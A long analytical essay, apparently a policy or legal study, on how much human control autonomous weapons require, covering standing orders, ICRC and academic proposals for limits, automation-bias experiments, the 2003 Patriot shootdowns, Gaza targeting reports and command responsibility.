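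The argument from authorisation is the strongest of the three in this case. The commander has recent reports, knows the weapon and can leave a village out of the search area. Six hours may still be too long in a busy district, and the commander should be able to recall the munitions or order a shorter search. If those conditions hold, it is reasonable to say the commander has judged the attack, even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

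In the second version, a higher headquarters authorises such searches across a province for 30 days. The precedents are of little help here, because only mines commonly remain active for so long, and the rules on mines restrict their use as well as permit it. The 1996 protocol allows scattered mines to remain active for 30 days, but it requires armies to record where they lay them. A mine also stays roughly where it fell, whereas a munition that searches a province can strike anywhere within it.

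A better comparison is with the standing orders of an air-defence force. A headquarters can set for months ahead what its batteries may fire at, but a crew on the spot still decides when to switch to automatic. The 30-day order could work the same way, setting outer limits within which other officers make their own decisions.

The argument from process supports that arrangement. Headquarters can contribute intelligence, legal advice and a list of prohibited areas, and an officer nearer the fighting can add what has changed since. If no one adds this, headquarters has judged only a type of radar in a province, and nobody has judged the attack on the twenty-fifth day.

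Authorisation also fails to justify attacks throughout the month. At the rate the farming district was changing, the headquarters could be almost certain that something important would change within the 30 days. Its order is defensible as permission to launch searches, provided a commander with current information approves each one. If the munitions launched themselves under the order, with no further human decision, none of the three arguments would justify the later attacks.

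The reason is the breadth of the order. Roff and Moyes's exclusion of higher commanders suggests that the reason is the rank of the officer who signed it, but a captain who signed the 30-day order would be in no better position than the headquarters.

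## Limits on targets, area and duration as a middle position

If the breadth of an order matters more than the rank of the officer who signs it, someone has to decide how narrow the order must be. A middle position between approval of each engagement and a general's standing order allows one human decision to cover several engagements, provided the commander confines the weapon tightly enough to foresee its effects. The commander can limit what the weapon strikes, where, for how long and how many times.

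### Three kinds of control

SIPRI and the ICRC worked out this position in a joint study, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which drew on a workshop in Stockholm where experts discussed fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Its standard is that users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it. Users must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The study found no combination of measures that suits every case, but it groups the measures into three kinds.

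Parameter controls fix the weapon's target profile, search area, running time and munitions. A crew can also load a list of places the weapon must not strike, and a rule that makes it stop or destroy itself if it leaves its area. A narrow target profile works best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and less well for objects such as bridges, whose status depends on how the enemy is using them.

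Controls on the environment are meant to keep civilians away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio, and an army can put up fences and signs. Armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that this did not reduce the danger to civilians.

Control through human–machine interaction lets people supervise the weapon, veto a strike or switch the weapon off. Boulanin and colleagues consider supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, but it can take many people. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots. The formula requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and a safety officer. If each of the company commander's 40 munitions counts as a vehicle with one payload, supervising them would take 81 people, much of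 the company.

When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stricter. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for example, the crew needs a narrower target profile and a dependable cut-off. A munition might need little supervision on the way to its search area and much more once it is armed and searching.

Boulanin and colleagues expect almost every use to need all three kinds of control. But jamming can make supervision impossible, and they doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat. Their standard, if applied consistently, would rule out many long searches near civilians when the crew expects to lose contact.

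The experts at the workshop disagreed about why the limits are needed. Some thought better technology would eventually make them unnecessary. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements in context, however good the weapon is. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, so governments could agree on limits without first settling whether a machine can ever carry out part of a legal duty.

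### The ICRC's proposals

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would permit the rest within limits on the type of target, the duration, the area and the scale of use. It has also suggested using them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and it wants people to supervise them and be able to intervene.

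In a paper for the UN expert talks, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and for a rule limiting the others to targets that are military objectives by nature. It urged governments to keep the elements already in the UN draft, which by December 2025 included limits on duration, area and the number of engagements.

People need stricter protection because their legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound is no longer a lawful target, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that a preset profile or a restricted area could account for such changes. The company commander's munitions would pass the ICRC's test on targets because they strike military radar vehicles and do not directly target their crews.

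The ICRC has not proposed a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A single figure would make little sense, since six hours over open sea may be safer than ten minutes over a market. But without figures, requiring limits rules out very little, because even the 30-day order for a province specifies a type of target, an area and a duration. Whether the limits are tight enough depends on what the commander can foresee.

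### Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the universities of Cagliari and Naples, want governments to agree in advance which weapons may operate with less human control. They think any single rule for all weapons will be too permissive or too strict. In their view, the Dutch "wider loop" is too permissive for a weapon that searches for hours, because the state can no longer fulfil its duty to protect civilians. They also think requiring full control for every weapon is too strict, because it would prohibit systems that only shoot down incoming rockets.

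Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, derive three roles for humans from the main objections to autonomous weapons. They later gave the roles these names:

- The fail-safe actor prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive damage. Software can make mistakes that a person would easily notice.
- The accountability attractor ensures that someone meets the legal conditions for responsibility. Otherwise the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer might each plausibly deny having intended or known about an unlawful strike.
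- The moral agency enactor ensures that a moral agent, which a machine is not, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

Human control has to secure all three. A very accurate weapon might seldom need a fail-safe actor, but under this model it would still need the other two.

The model then distinguishes five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

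| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | By agreed exception, such as for targets that people chose during planning |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises and can abort | By agreed exception, for defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome |
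| 5 | Selects and engages targets within a mission set at activation | Nothing further | Not allowed |

Levels 1 and 2 apply unless governments have agreed on an exception. Each exception is an if–then rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. One rule might be that if a system only intercepts rockets, a supervisor with a veto is enough. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts against an exception because it makes a weapon harder to predict.

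In a longer report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow level 3 for targets that nobody planned in advance, if a person confirms that there are no civilians in the area. They call level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

The company commander's 40 munitions operate at level 5. Adding a video link and a veto would move them to level 4, but the model's exception for that level is for defence, and these munitions loiter over enemy territory. Someone would therefore have to choose or approve each radar. Although Amoroso and Tamburrini present their model as an alternative to uniform rules, it requires human approval of each engagement for almost every offensive use.

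They later allowed a narrow exception at level 5, for missions so tightly limited in space and time that the choice of targets can clearly be traced to people. A salvo fired at one particular line of tanks would qualify. They were more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile when it searches a designated area by itself. The Royal Air Force had that missile modified for Afghanistan so that a person could pick the target with a laser, because the rules of engagement did not permit the autonomous mode. At least one experienced air force has therefore found that limiting the search area is not enough in some wars.

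The strict default also changes who benefits from a deadlock. The ICRC's scheme permits a use that breaks no limit or other rule of law, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's forbids it until governments agree otherwise. In a forum that works by consensus, a single state could therefore block an exception indefinitely. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope the prospect of exceptions will make a treaty more acceptable to military powers. This seems optimistic, because the exceptions mostly cover defensive systems that few governments object to, not the loitering weapons that armies now want.

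### A commander's judgement on a map

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approval of each engagement cannot be the main safeguard, because it requires a working link, enough time and an attentive operator. He thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt that one Ukrainian commander estimates at about 25 kilometres on each side of the front, and the operator's role often ends hundreds of metres before impact. Carey accepts that approval still works in quieter areas and for drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

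He would have commanders exercise their judgement by marking a map before a mission. They would divide the area into cells and give each one a risk class, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. Each weapon has a certified rating for the tasks it can perform. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated weapon may attack a defined class of target by itself until the expiry time. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating may do so, and any other needs direct human control.

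The weapon carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary even when nobody can communicate with it. It needs to do this because one flight might pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory. When the time expires, the weapon returns to its most restrictive mode. If it has lost satellite navigation and its position is too uncertain to identify which cell it is in, it should not attack autonomously.

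Armies already open areas to air attack for set periods and mark others as no-fire areas, so staffs would find much of this familiar. The records would also let investigators find out, after a wrong strike, who classified the cell and when, and how the weapon got its rating. Investigators could learn much less from an order that names only a province and a type of radar.

The scheme is a proposal, and Carey reports no trial of it. He acknowledges that the hard part is getting the classifications right and keeping them right as the battle moves. The workload could also be a serious problem. With cells of one square kilometre, the company commander would have 100 to classify, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at a minute each. At that rate, a headquarters reviewing a province of 10,000 square kilometres every six hours would need about 28 officers doing nothing else. Most cells would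 not change between reviews, but someone would still have to identify the ones that had.

Carey expects AI to draft the maps and people to make the final decision. But he criticises operators who approve machine-generated targets in seconds for passing off the machine's judgement as their own, and an officer who signs 1,000 machine-drafted cells in an hour would be doing much the same. Larger cells would reduce the work, but they could give a village and the fields around it the same rating.

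### How many strikes before someone checks

A limit on the number of strikes guards against a danger that the other limits may not cover, as the invented error rates used earlier illustrate.

With 40 strikes and an independent 2% chance of error in each, the average is 0.8 wrong strikes, and the chance of five or more is about 0.1%. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the average to 0.4 and the chance of at least one wrong strike from about 55% to about 33%.

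If the 2% is instead the chance of one shared fault, like the confused signal library described earlier, either all 40 strikes are wrong or none are. But if the commander launches them in four waves of ten, and a check finds the fault after the first wave, there can be no more than ten wrong strikes.

| Assumption | Average wrong strikes | Chance of at least one | Worst realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
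| Independent errors, no review | 0.8 | 55% | Four or five |
| Independent errors, reviewer catches half | 0.4 | 33% | Three or four |
| Shared fault, one launch of 40 | 0.8 | 2% | 40 |
| Shared fault, waves of ten, fault found after the first | 0.2 | 2% | Ten |

If errors are independent, four launches of ten munitions produce the same average of 0.8 wrong strikes as one launch of 40, unless the commander learns something between launches that makes later strikes more accurate. Smaller launches can prevent many of the wrong strikes a shared fault would cause, but only if someone examines the results of each launch before the next. Without that check, four launches of ten would still produce 40 wrong strikes.

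The checks also have to be reliable. If each has only an even chance of finding the fault, a fault present in the first wave has a one in eight chance of surviving all three checks and spoiling all four waves.

Someone who reviews each strike could be more useful against a shared fault than against scattered errors. Suppose the strikes come one at a time, and the reviewer has an even chance of catching each wrong one and halts all further strikes after the first catch. On average, about one wrong strike would get through before the halt. But if the reviewer relies on the same faulty signal library as the munitions, all 40 might get through.

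Limits on number can conflict with limits on time. If it takes two hours to get and study pictures of what a wave hit, the fourth wave cannot leave until six hours after the first, when the morning's reports on the area are out of date. A commander who had to finish the attack within two hours would avoid that problem, but would have to launch all 40 munitions before seeing any results. A better rule would limit the number of strikes between checks, instead of limiting only the total number or the total time, and would require fresh reports on the area at each check.

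### When civilians enter the area

Tighter limits can make it much less likely that a civilian vehicle will arrive unnoticed and trigger a strike. At the invented arrival rate used earlier, cutting the search from six hours over 100 square kilometres to two hours over 25 reduces the risk from about 45% to about 5%.

In a second article, Wood (2026) argues that limits set before launch can provide meaningful human control without any live oversight. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop. A commander who understands the weapon well enough to foresee its effects uses it to extend their will, as someone does when setting a thermostat.

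Wood again uses the example of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers or tractors. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it at night when the farmers are at home. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the commander was in control, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling where every fragment goes.

Wood is right that a risk of error does not in itself mean a loss of control. But his precautions depend on facts that can change after launch. For example, farmers sometimes harvest at night. He accepts that longer delays will require more extensive precautions, but a commander who has lost contact with the weapon may have controlled it in Wood's sense and still be unable to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

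Restricting the weapon to military objectives by nature does not solve this problem either, because civilians may arrive beside a lawful target. Boulanin and colleagues therefore require users to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon wherever there is a clear risk of such changes. If jamming makes that impossible, the weapon should search either for a very short time or only where civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as a closed area of sea or empty desert.

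### Who sets the limits

Amoroso and Tamburrini leave the main decisions to governments, while Carey gives them to commanders. Governments cannot know local details such as which village has a market on Thursday. Commanders might know, but they also want the mission to succeed and may be tempted to set too large a search area. Wood assumes that everyone involved acts in good faith. This is reasonable when asking whether control is possible, but a rule also has to work when an officer is tired, losing the battle and under pressure from superiors.

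Both problems would be smaller if each level could tighten the limits it received but not loosen them. A treaty might forbid targeting people, and a national review might then cap searches with a particular munition at six hours. Headquarters could exclude a town, and the company commander could shorten the search to two hours because of the market. An officer who wanted eight hours would have to go back to the reviewers. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that designers must build weapons that users can restrict, but that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

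### Whether the limits only redefine the attack

The commander's "reasonable certainty" is close to the test that Article 36 proposed in 2013, under which new circumstances may call for a new judgement. Boulanin and colleagues, like the ICRC, treat an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so limiting the area and time also limits the size of an attack. The objection that these limits amount to a definition of an attack is therefore largely correct.

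Wood regards the demand for control over "individual attacks" as a ban in disguise, because it would prohibit missile defences and weapons that scatter several warheads. It would if each strike counted as a separate attack and needed live human control. But Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, so its position is closer to Wood's than he suggests.

Even if the two approaches have the same aim, limits are easier to enforce. An investigator could see from a log that a munition searched 140 square kilometres when its limit was 100, whereas lawyers may argue for years about where an attack ends.

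Limits alone leave two gaps, however. An officer could launch ten munitions for one hour over five square kilometres without reading a single report on the area. The attack would satisfy every limit, but nobody would have judged it. Limits on each search also do not restrict how many searches an army runs, so the headquarters could fill its 30 days with searches that each stay within bounds. Closing both gaps requires a person with current information to decide before every launch, as Roff and Moyes ask.

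## What human approval of each strike achieves in practice

A rule that someone must approve each strike protects civilians only if that person can recognise a bad strike and stop it. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* describes broad agreement that simply approving a machine's suggestions is not enough. The evidence on what approvers do, very little of which involves autonomous weapons, comes from inquiries into friendly fire, experiments and disputed reports about Gaza.

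### Four conditions for a real decision

Suppose the company commander's 40 munitions had a video link and an officer had to approve every strike. Whether the officer exercised any judgement would depend on how much time they had, whether they had independent information, how well they understood the system and whether they were free to refuse.

Forty requests spread evenly over six hours would arrive nine minutes apart, which is probably enough time to think. But if aircraft approached and the enemy switched on ten radars at once, the officer might receive ten requests in a minute and have six seconds for each.

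Independent information is evidence from outside the munition's own recommendation. If the screen shows only a radar type and a confidence of 98%, the officer has nothing to check the recommendation against. Pictures from a second drone might show that the radar belongs to a civilian airfield.

The officer also has to understand which mistakes the munition tends to make, and how often. Otherwise they cannot tell which requests deserve suspicion.

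Finally, the officer must be able to reject a strike without being punished, and the munition must not strike if the officer doesn't respond. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, an officer with an hour to decide but no second source still has no way to check what the screen shows.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and ballistic missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members.

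Writing for CNAS in 2017, the psychologist John Hawley, who began working with the Patriot in the late 1970s, described its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement but the operator remains in the loop. Automatic mode took automation much further than earlier air-defence systems had.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes for the shootdowns, though it often lacked the data to pin them down exactly. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between the batteries and other air-defence units were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. A British inquiry thought a better understanding of the wider operation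 would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The software's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be false, which an operator who knew only that the software was very accurate would have no reason to expect. The actual record was not much better. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which corresponds to two aircraft and nine missiles.

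The crews may also have lost some of the skills they needed. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills for tracking everything in the air "have atrophied".

This evidence comes from real combat, which experiments cannot reproduce. But it concerns a few crews defending against fast missiles, and because the procedure was largely automatic, it is a poor test of what a well-informed approver could do. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success overall and recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

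Freedom to overrule a machine is not enough by itself, because people can also make things worse by using it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Experiments on automation bias

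Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz also presented the Pentagon's revised directive.) Participants had to decide from a partly obscured picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

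Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

These percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer was sometimes correct. The participants were members of the public answering a survey. Their answers show that background knowledge can affect how people use a decision aid, but not how a trained crew would behave.

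Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

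Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This may overstate how much people distrusted the AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in 44% of them, so we would expect about 519 trials in total if none were excluded, and the analysis covers 516. The researchers also caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

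The results suggest that military education might reduce automation bias, but they don't prove it. The cadets did the task in 2025, but the civilians did it in 2022, before AI chatbots were widely used. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. None had to approve dozens of strikes while tired or under fire, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice a danger that the machine failed to report.

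*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online briefly saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile.

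The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In those cases, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone, so they had nothing new to check. The cadets had only seconds for their first answer, but in the easier rounds they could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may partly explain why they resisted bad advice better. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but together they suggest that independent information can matter more than time. The earlier error calculation used a reviewer who caught half of all wrong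 strikes. In practice, a reviewer might catch most of them or very few, depending on what else the reviewer could see.

Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce military procedure and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Their figures are best read as a warning about what can happen when an uncertain person has only the machine to consult.

In a longer and more realistic study, *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma and had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice.

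After an assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the assistant gave the opposite advice. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The task also concerned moral trade-offs involving millions of deaths, not the approval of a target. But the two groups' results were similar, which makes it hard to blame the machine alone and suggests that officers who rely on a human staff may be just as easy to sway.

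### Target lists in Gaza

The reports from Gaza concern decision aids, not autonomous weapons. The software recommended targets, and people decided on the strikes and carried them out. The reports are relevant because they describe something close to human approval of each target on a very large scale.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. An earlier system, the Gospel, marked buildings (The Washington Times, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Unnamed intelligence officers said that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that they spent seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

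The Conversation quotes another unnamed source who described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding only a "rubber stamp". +972 also reported, in extracts published by Common Dreams, that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this description. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently.

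Both sides therefore agree that the military used software to process intelligence about suspected militants, but they disagree about what the human checks involved. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding does not establish how long anyone spent on a review. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

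Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before any individual review. An analyst could follow the procedure carefully and still approve a strike on weak evidence because the commanders had set the threshold too low.

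If the unnamed officers are right, a person approved each target without enough time or independent information to judge it. Checking that a target was male would hardly ever reveal that he was not a militant. If the reported accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake.

However, such short reviews would have been a choice, because the list was small enough to review more carefully. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer reviews in 25 days. An army that considered this too slow could have shortened the list.

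### When jamming cuts the link

The war in Ukraine puts pressure on armies to do without an operator's last-moment approval, because a drone that needs it will often fail to strike if the enemy jams the radio link. Armies can respond by letting the drone finish the attack itself, a capability known as terminal guidance. The operator finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. Software then follows the object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even after the operator loses the picture.

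If the operator loses the picture 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour flies the last 18 seconds on its own. The operator has still selected the object and judged the attack, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense.

But if the link fails before anyone has locked on to a target, the drone must choose one itself, and the operator has approved only an area and a type of object. A drone that loses contact as it crosses the front and attacks something 25 kilometres beyond, at the far edge of the jammed belt that Carey describes, will have flown for 15 minutes without contact.

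News reports may call both drones "AI-enabled", so such reports are a poor guide to how much target selection humans still do. Kateryna Stepanenko's 2025 study of Russian and Ukrainian AI drones for the Institute for the Study of War is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems, which Kahn and colleagues mention, are also decision aids that combine battlefield data and recommend actions to people. This evidence suggests that people were still choosing most targets in 2025, but it does not give the proportion, and drone technology has had more than a year to change since then. Both armies also have good reasons to keep reliable figures secret.

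Jamming is therefore a strong reason to allow approval to come before the last few seconds of flight, but a much weaker reason to let drones select targets, because an army can also use fibre-optic cables, lock on earlier or call off the strike. These options reduce range, sacrifice surprise or mean missing some targets, and a government that insists on human selection has to accept some of these drawbacks.

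### Schwarz's argument about human judgement

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that better conditions for the approver can be a sufficient remedy. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she challenges the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool and that its user remains fully in charge.

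Schwarz argues that complex technology shapes the people who use it. An AI targeting system selects and presents sensor data and determines the operator's options, at a speed and often by a process that the operator cannot follow. The operator becomes part of the system and gradually comes to reason in its terms, which favour speed and efficiency. She concludes that such systems "progressively close the spaces" in which people can act as moral agents, even if a human still gives the final approval.

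One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme intended to help vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The system offers a list of "objects of interest", and the army stresses that a human chooses from it. A gunner can reject everything on the list, but it directs their attention to things to shoot at and may make them less likely to ask whether to shoot at all.

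If Schwarz is right, operators could become worse at moral judgement after years of working with the system, even if the army gave them more time and better screens when approving strikes. She also applies her argument to systems that keep a human in the targeting process, so replacing autonomous weapons with decision aids would not solve the problem.

The available evidence supports only part of this. Holbrook and colleagues' participants readily gave up correct judgements, but they did so in a single session, so the study didn't measure gradual change. The Patriot crews did lose skills over 12 years, but the army's briefing attributed this to training that concentrated on one kind of threat, and the army could have trained them differently. The West Point results suggest the opposite, because the cadets had more experience of AI than the civilians and still followed its bad advice less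 often. In Tossell and colleagues' study, a human adviser changed people's minds about as often as a robot did.

To test her claim properly, researchers would have to follow operators for years and measure how well they judged targets without the machine at the start and at the end. Until someone does this, her argument is a reason for armies to keep practising unaided judgement, but it does not establish that human control is impossible.

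### What counts against approval, and what counts against commanders too

Jamming and extremely short warning times are direct objections to requiring approval of every engagement. An operator cannot approve a new target after losing contact with the drone, and cannot usefully consider each of a dozen missiles arriving within seconds, so the rule either prevents the strike or makes approval a formality. If the Gaza allegations are true, an army can also approve every target individually and still hardly examine any of them. It does not follow that the strikes would have been more careful without a reviewer.

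Most of the other findings apply equally to commanders who authorise attacks in advance. They too rely on summaries and recommendations, increasingly from machines. Before 2026, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the targeting pace of a staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A general who has minutes to consider many targets may be no better able to judge each one than a hurried operator.

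The Patriot failures also began with decisions made above the crews' level about how to train the operators, how to connect the batteries and how far to automate the procedure. In Gaza, on Kahn and colleagues' reading, it was commanders who accepted a certain level of confidence. A commander normally has more time than an operator and can consult specialists. But a mistake in a commander's authorisation can affect every strike made under it, while a careless approver lets through one bad strike at a time.

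Senior officers may also be prone to automation bias. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, so it does not show whether an officer would notice a false recommendation.

The differences between the experiments mainly show that armies need to design approval well. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Telling trained people how reliable a system is may therefore help them decide when to trust it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in a study of meal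 planning, but it is unknown whether they would work in targeting.

For the 40 munitions, the approving officer would need pictures from a source other than the munitions' own sensors. The software could limit how many requests arrive at once and treat an unanswered request as refused. The army could test the approval step in exercises by mixing false targets with real ones. If officers approved most of the false targets, the step would not be protecting anyone. The army would then have to change it or use the munitions only where the commander could judge the whole attack before launch.

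## Accountability and the moral claim that each killing needs a human decision

Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than any soldier, many people would object to letting it kill without a human decision. Some want a person who can answer for a wrongful death. Others think it is wrong to kill anyone unless a human has considered that particular case. Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles for humans cover both concerns, but accountability and the moral objection support different thresholds.

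### Command responsibility

A commander who orders soldiers to shoot civilians commits a war crime directly. Command responsibility applies to commanders who gave no such order. It makes them criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes under three conditions:

- The commander had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did.
- The commander knew about the crimes or should have known.
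- The commander did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the people who committed them.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller points out that the doctrine applies at every level, from front-line officers to the commander-in-chief. Commanders must also seek out information that is reasonably available, so they cannot avoid liability by not asking questions.

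The doctrine fits weapons poorly because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime. A munition has no intentions, so it commits no crime when it hits a school bus. If a commander launched it to kill the children, a court could convict the commander directly, because the munition was only the means. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the result.

### The accountability gap

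Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that autonomous weapons could commit unlawful acts for which nobody would be criminally responsible. Punishing the weapon would make no sense, and even a commander who knew of the danger might be unable to prevent the act because communications had failed, the weapon was too fast, or only specialists could reprogram it.

Roff had made a similar argument in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2011). She imagined a war in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their own objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She argued that the commander of robots that learn in this way has neither the knowledge nor the control that command responsibility requires. She also rejected strict liability, which would hold the commander responsible regardless of fault, because it would undermine the whole doctrine by making a commander who had taken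 every precaution as guilty as one who had taken none.

The gap is narrower for simpler weapons, such as the company commander's 40 munitions, which cannot rewrite their objectives. If the commander launches them knowing that a civilian van emits the same signal as the enemy's radars, a court can examine that decision without relying on command responsibility.

A commander who was merely careless is harder to convict. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff said the law of armed conflict has no doctrine of negligence, and that even recklessness is sometimes not enough to hold anyone responsible. Human Rights Watch considered civil liability for negligence as an alternative. But Peter Asaro, a philosopher interviewed with Roff, said international law gives the victims of bombs and missiles no way to sue the manufacturers.

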